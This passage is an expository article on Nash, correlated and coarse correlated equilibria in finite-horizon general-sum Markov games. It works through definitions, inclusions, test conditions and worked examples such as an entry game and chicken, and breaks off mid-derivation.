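# Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum Markov games: definitions, inclusions and existence

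## Markov games, policies and values

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several players who act simultaneously over a sequence of steps. At each step, the players' actions in the current situation determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next situation. Game theorists have studied the model since the 1950s, and it is the standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another. The main question about a Markov game is which joint plans are stable, meaning that no player gains by departing from the plan alone. Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium are the three usual answers. They differ in whether players may coordinate through a shared random signal and in which departures must bring no gain. All three are defined by comparing the values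 of policies, so this section defines policies and values first.

Markov games go back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, Shapley's model had two players with zero-sum payoffs, finitely many states and moves, and a positive chance of termination at every step. The chance of termination keeps expected totals finite. As Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, if $s$ is the smallest stopping probability and $M$ the largest single payoff, a player's expected total cannot exceed $M + (1-s)M + (1-s)^2M + \dots = M/s$. Much of the recent work on learning instead keeps totals finite by fixing the number of steps in advance. It also allows any number of players and general-sum payoffs.

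### The model

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, write the finite-horizon, general-sum Markov game with $m$ players as a tuple

$$\mathrm{MG}\big(H,\ \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A_i\}_{i=1}^m,\ \{\mathbb P_h\}_{h=1}^H,\ \{r_i\}_{i=1}^m\big).$$

- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps after which the game ends. One run through all $H$ steps is an episode.
- $\mathcal S$ is the finite set of states. A state is everything about the current situation that matters for rewards and for what comes next.
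- $\mathcal A_i$ is the finite set of actions of player $i$. A joint action $\boldsymbol a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ lists one action per player, and $\mathcal A=\mathcal A_1\times\dots\times\mathcal A_m$ is the set of all joint actions.
- $\mathbb P_h(s'\mid s,\boldsymbol a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the players take joint action $\boldsymbol a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.
- $r_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)$ is the reward of player $i$ for that same state, joint action and step.

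An episode starts in a fixed state $s_1$. At step $h$, every player sees the state $s_h$ and all players choose actions simultaneously. Each player then sees the others' actions and receives a reward, and the game moves to $s_{h+1}$. The episode ends when it reaches $s_{H+1}$. The fixed start and deterministic rewards are for convenience, and Jin and colleagues note that their results extend to random starts and random rewards. Many papers also restrict rewards to the interval $[0,1]$. This loses no generality, because multiplying a player's rewards by a positive factor, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change how that player ranks policies.

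The game is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend on the current state and joint action but not on earlier ones. Both the transition probabilities and the rewards may also depend on the step $h$. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards need not be related, so the model includes two-player zero-sum games ($r_2=-r_1$), fully cooperative games (all rewards equal) and everything in between.

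Two familiar models are special cases. When $H=1$, the players act once and collect their rewards, so the game is a one-step game, also called a normal-form or strategic game. When $m=1$, the tuple is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting over time. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* obtains the same reduction by making one of two players a dummy with no influence. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares the two models symbol by symbol and finds that the game differs only in replacing the single action with a tuple of actions and the single reward with a list of rewards, each with one entry per player.

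The tuple of actions makes the game large, because the number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in every state. The list of rewards removes the notion of a best policy. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy, but in a game a player's best policy depends on what the others do.

### The entry game

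A game with two steps and two players is enough to show most of what can happen. In the entry game, player 1 moves first and chooses Stop or Enter. Stop pays player 1 an amount of 5/4, pays player 2 nothing, and ends play. Enter pays nobody yet and leads to a state $b$, where both players choose B or S at the same time. The rewards at $b$, with player 1's first in each pair, are:

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
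|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players want to match, but player 1 prefers to match on B and player 2 on S. Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes.

In the notation above, $m=2$ and $H=2$, and the three states are the start $s_1$, $b$, and an end state $e$ in which every reward is zero. The transitions are deterministic, with $\mathbb P_1(e\mid s_1,\text{Stop})=1$ and $\mathbb P_1(b\mid s_1,\text{Enter})=1$, so any randomness in play comes from the players. Player 2 has only one action at $s_1$. The tuple gives each player one action set for the whole game, but letting the set vary with the state is harmless. Shapley's original model already allowed this, since in Kalogiannis's account each state's payoff table has its own dimensions.

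### Policies

A policy is a complete rule for playing. In its most general form, as Jin and colleagues define it, a policy for player $i$ consists of one map for each step, and the map for step $h$ selects the action

$$a_{i,h}=\pi_{i,h}\big(\omega;\ s_1,\boldsymbol a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},\boldsymbol a_{h-1};\ s_h\big).$$

A policy takes a random sample $\omega$ from some probability space $\Omega$, the history of all earlier states and joint actions, and the current state, and outputs an action. The sample $\omega$ is drawn once, before the first step, and stays fixed until the end. A single draw is enough because $\omega$ can be a long string of random digits, with some set aside for each step. A policy whose output never depends on $\omega$ is deterministic.

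A Markov policy depends only on the step and the current state, and it randomizes independently at each step. It therefore reduces to a table of probabilities $\pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s)$. In a game with three states and two players with two actions each, there are $12^9\times 3$ possible histories by the tenth step, about 15 billion, and a history-dependent policy may respond differently to each one. A Markov policy for all ten steps needs only thirty probability distributions. However, it cannot respond to earlier actions, for instance by punishing a broken agreement, unless the state contains some information about them.

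Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, singles out an even narrower class, the stationary policies, which depend only on the current state and not on the step or the history. With a fixed horizon this class is usually too narrow, because good play depends on the time left. For example, an action that lowers the current reward but raises the next one may be worth taking at step 1 but not at step $H$, the last step. In the entry game these distinctions make no difference, because only one history leads to $b$ and $b$ occurs only at step 2.

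The distinction between product and correlated policies matters much more there. A joint policy collects one policy per player, all of which take the same $\omega$ as input, and Jin and colleagues write it $\pi=\pi_1\odot\dots\odot\pi_m$. It is a product policy, written $\pi_1\times\dots\times\pi_m$, if $\omega$ splits into independent parts $(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m)$ and each player uses only their own part, so that the players randomise privately. Without this restriction the joint policy is correlated, and $\omega$ acts as a shared signal. A player's recommendation is the action that a correlated policy assigns to them, given $\omega$ and the history.

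For Markov policies the difference is easy to see in the numbers. A Markov correlated policy attaches to each step and state an arbitrary probability distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ over joint actions, while a Markov product policy must satisfy

$$\pi_h(\boldsymbol a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^m \pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s).$$

At state $b$, a product policy has two free parameters, each player's probability of choosing B. A correlated policy has three, because the probabilities of the four joint actions must sum to one.

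General correlated policies can also link one step to another. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) uses a single seed $\omega$, drawn at the start of the episode, for every step. Suppose two players face the table at $b$ twice in a row. One coin tossed at the start could have them play (B,B) both times or (S,S) both times, whereas a Markov correlated policy would toss a new coin for the second round. Each player expects a total of 3 either way, but with the single coin, anyone who has seen the first round already knows the second. That knowledge is valuable to a player considering a deviation, so the definitions of equilibrium have to account for it.

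We write $\pi_{-i}$ for the joint policy of all players except $i$. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) obtains it from $\pi$ by summing over player $i$'s actions, which gives the marginal distribution over the other players' actions. This preserves any correlation among the other players.

### Values

The value of a joint policy for player $i$ is that player's expected total reward when everyone follows it:

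$$V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s_1)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h}(s_h,\boldsymbol a_h)\ \Big|\ s_1\Big].$$

The expectation is over the random transitions and $\omega$. Starting the sum at a later step $h$ in state $s$ gives $V^\pi_{i,h}(s)$, player $i$'s value from that point on.

For a Markov policy, correlated or not, nobody needs to enumerate whole episodes to compute this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, use the standard backward recursion, known as the Bellman equation, here written for $m$ players. It begins after the last step, where nothing remains to earn, and works towards the first:

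$$V^{\pi}_{i,H+1}(s)=0,$$

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)=r_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)+\sum_{s'}\mathbb P_h(s'\mid s,\boldsymbol a)\,V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s'),$$

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_{\boldsymbol a}\pi_h(\boldsymbol a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a).$$

The middle line gives the value of a joint action, which is the current reward plus the expected value of the next state. The last line averages this value over the joint actions the policy might select. The recursion is valid because neither the transitions nor a Markov policy depends on the past, so the value from $s$ onwards is the same however play reached $s$. For a history-dependent policy, the same calculation works with histories in place of states, done once for each $\omega$ and then averaged over $\omega$. At each step $h$ and state $s$, the numbers $Q^\pi_{i,h}(s,\cdot)$ for all players are the payoffs of an ordinary one-step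 game, called the stage game.

"Value" also has an older meaning. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the amount that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent. Garrido-Merchán computes both kinds of value for an infinite game that alternates between two states, with discount factor 0.9. Under one pair of policies, player 1's average payoffs are −0.3 in the first state and 1.75 in the second. The values therefore solve $V(0)=-0.3+0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1)=1.75+0.9\,V(0)$, which gives $V(0)\approx 6.71$. The value of the game from the same state is about 4.74. Player 1 earns the difference because this opponent plays badly. A high $V^\pi$ for one player therefore doesn't show that this player's policy is good, because $V^\pi$ also depends on the other players' policies.

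Now take the entry game and let player 1 choose Enter for certain. Suppose first that at $b$ the players share one fair coin, with heads meaning (B,B) and tails meaning (S,S). Nothing follows step 2, so the stage game at $b$ is just the table of rewards, and

$$V_{1,2}(b)=\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac32,\qquad V_{2,2}(b)=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2=\tfrac32 .$$

Enter pays nothing itself, so one step back the values at $s_1$ are also 3/2 each. Suppose instead that each player tosses a private fair coin. All four joint actions then have probability 1/4, half the time the players miss each other, and

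$$V_{1,2}(b)=\tfrac14(2+0+0+1)=\tfrac34,\qquad V_{2,2}(b)=\tfrac14(1+0+0+2)=\tfrac34 .$$

Each player chooses B half the time in both cases, so the players' individual probabilities alone do not determine the values. Player 1 gets 5/4 from Stop, which lies between its values in the two cases, so whether entering is better than stopping depends on which kind of coin the players use at $b$.

No other choice of private probabilities closes the gap. Let player 1 choose B with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. At $b$, player 1 expects $2pq+(1-p)(1-q)$ and player 2 expects $pq+2(1-p)(1-q)$. These are equal exactly when $p+q=1$, and then both are $3p(1-p)$, which is at most 3/4. Players who randomise independently at $b$ can get a total of 3 only by always playing (B,B) or always playing (S,S), and then one gets twice as much as the other.

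### What the shared coin requires

The shared coin does not change the rewards or transition probabilities, but both players must observe its outcome before they act at $b$. Computer programs usually do this with a common random seed, from which each program generates the same sequence of pseudo-random draws. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) assumes that the agents share such a seed. *Õ(T^{-1}) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) treats the seed as a virtual coordinator and describes its use as standard in decentralised learning.

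In Jin and colleagues' method, players coordinate their actions with a single broadcast. Each player trains separately, seeing only the states and their own actions and rewards, and records the policies they used in each of $K$ training episodes. Before the final policy is used, the broadcast gives all players the same seed. At every step, the seed determines which training episode to copy, and each player uses their own policy from that episode. They need no further messages because they all see the same states. The method also avoids writing out a probability for every joint action. With ten players and ten actions each, a table of these probabilities would have ten billion entries for every step and state, whereas the separate records need a hundred for every step, state and training episode.

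However, Liu and colleagues point out that executing a correlated policy takes the players' cooperation, and a player who has received the seed can still deviate from the policy.

Players who observe one another's actions can sometimes generate shared randomness themselves. Suppose player 2 had two buttons at $s_1$, neither of which affected any reward or transition. Player 2 could press one at random, and after Enter both players could choose B if it was the left button and S if it was the right. Each player's expected payoff would then be 3/2, with no outside signal. This would be a product policy, because only player 2 randomises and player 1 reacts to the history. It would not be a Markov policy, because the state $b$ does not record which button was pressed. In the entry game as defined, player 2 has only one action at $s_1$, so shared randomness has to come from outside the game.

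## The three definitions

To define an equilibrium of a Markov game, one has to settle two questions: which joint policies are candidates, and which deviations must not pay. A deviation is a change of policy by a single player while everyone else keeps to theirs. The three standard notions combine the answers like this:

| | Candidates | Deviations that must not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | Product policies only | Any policy for one player that ignores the others' random signal |
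| **Coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE)** | Any joint policy | Any policy for one player that ignores the others' random signal |
| **Correlated equilibrium (CE)** | Any joint policy | Any strategy modification, which is a rule that turns the recommendations a player hears into actions |

In the entry game, suppose player 1 enters and a shared coin then selects (B,B) or (S,S), which gives each player 3/2 on average. If player 1 ignores the coin, they can get at most 5/4, by stopping, because entering yields at most 1. If player 2 ignores the coin, they can get at most 1. Neither player gains by abandoning the policy, so it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because it is not a product policy.

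### Best responses

A best response is the best policy that player $i$ can choose without access to the others' randomness. Jin and colleagues write its value as

$$V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)=\max_{\pi_i'}V_{i,1}^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s_1).$$

The symbol $\times$ means that player $i$ may use private random numbers but not the others' $\omega$. Player $i$ does not need random numbers, however. A randomised policy is an average over deterministic ones, so at least one deterministic policy does as well as the average. A finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the maximum exists.

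A best response can depend on $\omega$ only through the history, which may reveal it. Suppose again that two players face the table at $b$ twice in a row and that one coin settles both rounds. If player 1 gives up the coin, the best choice in the first round is B, for an expected reward of 1. Player 2's first action then shows how the coin fell, so player 1 can match in the second round, for an expected 3/2 and a total of 5/2. If the players tossed a new coin for the second round, the first round would reveal nothing about it and player 1 could get only 2. Following the coin gives an expected total of 3 in both cases, so player 1 still loses by deviating.

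A best response to a history-dependent policy may have to depend on the history. If the other players' policies are Markov, however, player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so some best response is Markov and deterministic, as Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*.

### Strategy modifications

A strategy modification $\phi_i$ leaves player $i$ connected to the shared signal. It consists of one map per step,

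$$a_i'=\phi_{i,h}\big(s_1,\boldsymbol a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},\boldsymbol a_{h-1};\ s_h;\ a_i\big).$$

Let $\tau_h=(s_1,\boldsymbol a_1,\dots,s_h)$ be the history up to step $h$, which contains the earlier states and joint actions and the current state. The function $\phi_{i,h}$ takes this history and the action that the policy recommends to player $i$, and returns the action that player $i$ takes instead, which may be the same one. The original policy plays $\pi_{i,h}(\omega,\tau_h)$, and the modified policy, written $\phi_i\diamond\pi_i$, plays $\phi_{i,h}(\tau_h,\pi_{i,h}(\omega,\tau_h))$.

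When everyone else keeps to the original policy, the resulting joint policy is $(\phi_i\diamond\pi_i)\odot\pi_{-i}$, or $\phi_i\diamond\pi$ for short. The notation uses $\odot$ rather than $\times$ because the same $\omega$ still determines both player $i$'s recommendation and the others' actions. Jin and colleagues note that adding private randomness to the modification gains nothing here either.

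At $b$ in the entry game, player 1 has two actions and so four possible maps from recommendations to actions: obey, do the opposite, always play B, or always play S. Under the coin policy, obeying is best. When player 1 hears B, she knows that player 2 will also play B, so obeying yields 2 and switching yields 0. When she hears S, obeying yields 1 and switching yields 0. Player 2's case is symmetric, and player 1 gains nothing by playing Stop when told to enter. The coin policy is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

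### The formulas

A product policy $\pi$ is an ε-approximate **Nash equilibrium** if

$$\max_{i}\Big(V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-V_{i,1}^{\pi}\Big)(s_1)\le\varepsilon .$$

In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, a player who switches to a best response while the others keep their policies raises their expected total reward by at most ε. In an exact Nash equilibrium, ε = 0, so no player gains by switching.

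A joint policy $\pi$, correlated or not, is an ε-approximate **coarse correlated equilibrium** if

$$\max_{i}\Big(V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-V_{i,1}^{\pi}\Big)(s_1)\le\varepsilon .$$

The inequality is identical and so is its reading. The only change is that $\pi$ no longer has to be a product policy.

A joint policy $\pi$ is an ε-approximate **correlated equilibrium** if

$$\max_{i}\max_{\phi_i}\Big(V_{i,1}^{\phi_i\diamond\pi}-V_{i,1}^{\pi}\Big)(s_1)\le\varepsilon .$$

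No player can gain more than ε in expected total reward by using a rule that replaces recommended actions with other actions. Setting ε = 0 again gives the exact definition.

The left-hand side of each inequality is the gap, the most that any player can gain by a permitted deviation. Song and colleagues call it the NE-gap in the Nash case. The gap is in the same units as total reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, totals lie between 0 and $H$, so an ε of 0.1 is a much stricter standard in a game of 100 steps than in a game of one step.

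Because of the maximum over $i$, the gap is the largest gain available to any one player. For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues instead add the two players' possible gains. Neither gain can be negative there, so the sum is between one and two times the larger gain.

The left-hand side is zero in an exact Nash equilibrium, because a player's current policy is one of the candidates for the best response. It is also zero in an exact correlated equilibrium, because one permitted modification is to obey every recommendation. It can be negative in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Under the coin policy, for example, deviating lowers player 1's value by at least 1/4 and player 2's by at least 1/2, so the left-hand side is −1/4.

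Jin and colleagues write "= 0" in their exact definition of coarse equilibrium, which taken literally would exclude the coin policy. Their approximate definition uses "≤ ε", and Song and colleagues define the exact notion by setting ε = 0 in that inequality, which is the sensible reading. The coin policy also satisfies "= 0" if a player's options include not deviating, because its gap is then zero.

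### Deciding before or after the recommendation

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria differ in timing. Farina (2024), in *Setting and equilibria*, describes a trusted mediator who draws a joint action at random from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only their own part, as a recommendation the mediator can't enforce. Players decide whether to commit to the recommendation before the mediator makes it in a coarse correlated equilibrium, and after hearing it in a correlated equilibrium.

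In the formulas too, a player deviating from a coarse correlated equilibrium must opt out before the episode starts and never receives a recommendation, because the best response $\pi_i'$ is independent of $\omega$. A player using a strategy modification receives one recommendation at each step and decides each time whether to follow it.

Deciding later is an advantage, and a game from Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, shows how large it can be. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, their retrospective on the subject, work through the example:

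| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The mediator picks one of the three cells on the diagonal, (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right), with probability 1/3 each. If both players commit, player 1 expects (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If player 1 opts out, they know only that player 2 is equally likely to play each column. Top then gives (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3, Middle also gives 8/3, and Bottom gives 1, so opting out lowers player 1's expected payoff by at least 4/3. The same calculation holds for player 2, so the mediator's distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

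Suppose the players can instead decide whether to deviate after they hear their recommendations. If player 1 hears Bottom, player 1 knows that player 2 has heard Right. Against Right, Bottom gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and Top gives 4, so player 1 switches. This happens a third of the time, for an expected gain of 2/3. Player 2 has the same incentive to switch on hearing Centre, because Left would give 4 instead of 2. The distribution therefore has a gap of 2/3 as a correlated equilibrium and no gap as a coarse correlated equilibrium.

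The only correlated equilibrium of this game, and so its only Nash equilibrium, is (Top, Left), which gives each player a payoff of 3. Both players would be better off if they could bind themselves in advance. As Forges and Ray say, coarse correlated equilibrium requires some commitment from the players. It suits cases where a player gives up control permanently, for instance to a program that nobody will interrupt. If a player can override the program after seeing its next move, the coarse condition does not guarantee that the player will leave it running.

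### One-step origins

All three notions were first defined for single-step games. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) contrasted his theory with von Neumann and Morgenstern's earlier work on coalitions. He assumed that players form no coalitions and choose independently, "without collaboration or communication". In Markov games, this assumption becomes the requirement that $\pi$ be a product policy.

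Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped the requirement that players randomise independently. According to Forges and Ray, his main interest was in players who randomise with devices whose odds they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlation under agreed odds was a special case, which Rosenthal named "correlated equilibrium" in a paper the same year. In Aumann's model, each player learns something about a random event outside the game and then acts. The players are in equilibrium if no player can do better by acting differently, given what they have learned.

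His examples show what this buys. One of them contains the following smaller game, known as chicken, which Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses on its own:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A device draws X, Y or Z with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the draw was X, and plays Bottom if it was and Top if it wasn't. Player 2 learns only whether the draw was Z, and plays Right if it was and Left if it wasn't. The outcomes (Bottom, Left), (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) each occur a third of the time, and each player's expected payoff is 5.

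Neither player wants to deviate. If player 1 learns that the draw was X, she knows that player 2 will play Left, so Bottom gives her 7 and Top gives her 6. If she learns that the draw was not X, player 2 is equally likely to play Left or Right, so Top gives her 4 on average and Bottom 3.5. The Nash equilibria of chicken have payoffs (2, 7), (7, 2) and (14/3, 14/3). The two players' payoffs sum to at most 28/3 in each, so no lottery over Nash equilibria can match the device's total of 10.

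The 1987 paper puts the definition in the form that the Markov-game literature adopted. Chance draws a joint action and suggests to each player their own part of it, and a deviation is any function of the player's own suggestion. Let $p(\boldsymbol a)$ be the probability of joint action $\boldsymbol a$ and $u_i$ the payoff of player $i$. The condition is

$$\sum_{\boldsymbol a}p(\boldsymbol a)\,u_i(\boldsymbol a)\ \ge\ \sum_{\boldsymbol a}p(\boldsymbol a)\,u_i\big(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i}\big)\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every }\phi_i:\mathcal A_i\to\mathcal A_i .$$

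With $H=1$, Jin and colleagues' definition reduces to this one. Aumann also proved that the condition holds exactly when, for each suggestion that has positive probability, no other action gives the player a higher expected payoff given that suggestion. This is because a player may change the response to one suggestion and obey all the rest, so a gain after any single suggestion is also a gain overall.

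The two versions look different because Aumann's 1974 players may learn more about the random event than which action to take. In a one-step game this doesn't matter, because an action that is best given each of several pieces of information is also best for a player who knows only that one of them turned up. If we replace everything a player learns with the action it leads to, the result is still an equilibrium. In games with more than one step, how much players learn and when they learn it do matter, so theorists have defined several versions of correlated equilibrium.

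Aumann used correlated equilibrium to answer the complaint that Nash equilibrium gives no reason why a player should expect the others to play their parts. He assumed that the players start from the same probabilities over all states of the world, and that each maximises expected payoff given their own information. He showed that, under these assumptions, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium distribution. For a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices must also be independent of one another.

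Forges and Ray describe a laboratory experiment by Duffy and Feltovich on whether people obey a mediator when playing chicken. Subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria, but only 53% of those from devices that were not.

The coarse notion came last. Moulin and Vial wanted to know when correlation could improve on Nash equilibrium, and for this they considered a wider body of correlation schemes than Aumann's. In one step, the condition for their notion is

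$$\sum_{\boldsymbol a}p(\boldsymbol a)\,u_i(\boldsymbol a)\ \ge\ \sum_{\boldsymbol a}p(\boldsymbol a)\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every fixed action } b_i .$$

The deviator now picks one action $b_i$ in advance, regardless of what the mediator would have suggested. The extension is useful in economics. Forges and Ray report that in a standard model of competing firms with linear demand and constant costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. For a class of games that includes some duopolies, coarse correlated equilibria do substantially better. Moulin and Vial did not use the word "coarse", which appeared in a 2004 book by Young after researchers studying learning in repeated games had rediscovered the notion as the "Hannan set".

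### Testing at the start or at every state

In a one-step game there is only one place to test a policy. A Markov game offers a choice. Jin and colleagues and Song and colleagues compare values at the start $s_1$ and nowhere else. Liu and colleagues demand more of an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, namely

$$V_{i,h}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s)\le V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)\qquad\text{for every player } i,\ \text{step } h \text{ and state } s,$$

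where the left-hand side is the value of the best response for a player who starts in state $s$ at step $h$. Their exact correlated equilibrium has the same form, with the best modification in place of the best response. Their approximate versions go back to testing at the start alone, so putting ε = 0 into their approximate definition does not recover their exact one. A reader who moves between papers has to check which test is in force.

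Liu and colleagues define their equilibria for Markov policies. For a history-dependent policy, the test would have to cover every history, not only every state. They also let a modification depend on the step, the state and the recommendation, but not on earlier play. This restriction does not matter for a Markov policy, because earlier play does not affect what follows once the current state is known.

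In the entry game, the two tests can give different results. Suppose player 1 chooses Stop, and at $b$ the policy has player 1 play B and player 2 play S, a mismatch. From the start, player 1 gets 5/4. Entering would give player 1 0 by playing B at $b$, or 1 by playing S. Player 2 gets 0 and cannot change that by acting differently at $b$, which play never reaches. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the policy is an exact Nash equilibrium from the start.

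At $b$, the plan gives both players 0, and either could gain 1 by switching alone, player 1 to S or player 2 to B. The start-only test misses this because player 1 never enters, but if player 1 entered by mistake, neither player would want to follow the plan. Suppose instead that player 1 keeps Stop and both players choose S at $b$. Then neither can gain by switching at $b$, and player 1 still prefers the 5/4 from stopping to the 1 from entering. This policy passes at every state and produces the same play as before.

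Daskalakis and colleagues, who study discounted games with no last step, call a policy "perfect" if it passes the test at every state. Economists call a perfect Nash equilibrium a Markov perfect equilibrium. Requiring a policy to pass at every state is more natural when the game is known, but it is a problem for programs that must learn the game by playing it. A state that players can hardly ever reach yields almost no data, so a learner can't tell what good play there would be. Daskalakis and colleagues note that, for this reason, perfect coarse equilibria whose policies may vary with the step are feasible to compute but impossible to learn from play.

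### How large a gap can the start-only test miss?

At states that play does reach, the start-only test still gives some protection. Let $\pi$ be a Markov product policy that is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium from the start, and suppose that under $\pi$ play reaches state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $\rho>0$. Let

$$g=V_{i,h}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)$$

be the most that player $i$ could gain from that point on. Player $i$ can then deviate as follows:

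1. Follow $\pi_i$ up to step $h$.
2. If the state at step $h$ is $s$, play the best response from there to the end.
3. If it is any other state, keep following $\pi_i$.

Nothing changes before step $h$, so play still reaches $s$ with probability $\rho$. Episodes that miss $s$ are worth the same to player $i$ as before, and episodes that pass through $s$ are worth $g$ more on average. The total gain is $\rho g$. This deviation is one of the policies that the best response from the start competes with, so its gain is at most ε. Therefore

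$$\rho g\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad g\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}.$$

The same argument works for a Markov correlated equilibrium, with $g$ as the most that player $i$ could gain from $s$ by modifying recommendations. The player obeys every recommendation until step $h$, applies the best modification from there on if the state is $s$, and otherwise keeps obeying. Both deviations rely on memory, since a player at a later step must know whether play went through $s$. Jin and colleagues' definitions allow this, because policies and modifications may depend on the history. The argument does not work for coarse correlated equilibria, and the bound itself can fail there, because a player deviating from one cannot follow the recommendations for a while and then opt out.

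The entry game comes close to the bound. Suppose the players keep (B,S) at $b$, and player 1 chooses Enter with probability $\rho$ and Stop otherwise. Player 1's expected payoff is $\tfrac54(1-\rho)$, and player 1 could gain $\tfrac54\rho$ by always stopping. Player 2 could gain $\rho$ by playing B at $b$. The gap from the start is the larger gain, $\tfrac54\rho$, so the bound allows a gap of 5/4 at $b$, where the true gap is 1. With $\rho=1/100$, the policy is a 1/80-approximate Nash equilibrium, although each player could gain 1 by deviating at $b$, which they reach on average once in a hundred episodes.

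When ε is zero, so is $g$, however small $\rho$ is. A Markov policy that is an exact Nash or correlated equilibrium from the start can therefore fail the test only at states that play never reaches.

Suppose we want the gap in an approximate equilibrium to stay below 0.1 at every state that play reaches at least once in a hundred episodes. The bound guarantees this only if the gap from the start is below 0.001. The number of training episodes that Jin and colleagues require for an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a target a hundred times smaller needs about ten thousand times as many episodes.

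## What a deviating player is allowed to know

Under Jin and colleagues' definition of a strategy modification, a deviating player can use the history of play and the current recommendation. Other papers on Markov games let the deviator know less or more, and most still call the result a correlated equilibrium. The difference matters because a policy can be an exact equilibrium against one kind of deviator while another kind can gain a lot by deviating.

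Write $\hat a_h$ for the recommendation that player $i$ hears at step $h$. The history $\tau_h$ records the actions that the players took, so it shows what player $i$ heard earlier only where player $i$ obeyed. The literature contains four kinds of modification:

- A memoryless modification uses the step, the current state and the current recommendation, so that $a_h'=\phi_h(s_h,\hat a_h)$. Liu and colleagues define correlated equilibrium this way, and so do Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.
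- A history-based modification adds the history of play, so that $a_h'=\phi_h(\tau_h,\hat a_h)$. Jin and colleagues and Song and colleagues use it. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, use a version that can also randomise the replacement action.
- A full-recall modification adds every earlier recommendation, so that $a_h'=\phi_h(\tau_h,\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_h)$.
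- A plan-based modification replaces one whole policy with another. Player $i$ sees the entire recommended policy before play begins, including what it prescribes in states that play may never reach. A policy that survives these modifications is a normal-form correlated equilibrium, or NFCE.

Papers use the term "correlated equilibrium" with different kinds of modification. Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin co-wrote one paper with memoryless modifications and another with history-based ones. They then used plan-based ones in Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, where each player observes only part of the situation. All three papers use the same name and almost the same notation. Song and colleagues write that their definition follows Liu and colleagues' memoryless one, but their modifications also depend on the history.

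Each kind on the list allows everything that the kinds above it allow, because a player with a longer record can ignore the extra part, and a player who holds the whole plan can look up each recommendation as play unfolds. A policy's gap therefore never decreases as we go down the list, and the set of equilibria never grows.

### Markov policies

If the policy is Markov, the best memoryless, history-based and full-recall modifications all have the same value. To prove this, suppose that play is in state $s$ at step $h$ and that player $i$ has just heard $\hat a$. A Markov policy draws the joint action afresh at every step. Given everything player $i$ knows, the probability that the others take $a_{-i}$ is therefore

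$$\pi_h(a_{-i}\mid s,\hat a)=\frac{\pi_h(\hat a,a_{-i}\mid s)}{\sum_{a'_{-i}}\pi_h(\hat a,a'_{-i}\mid s)} .$$

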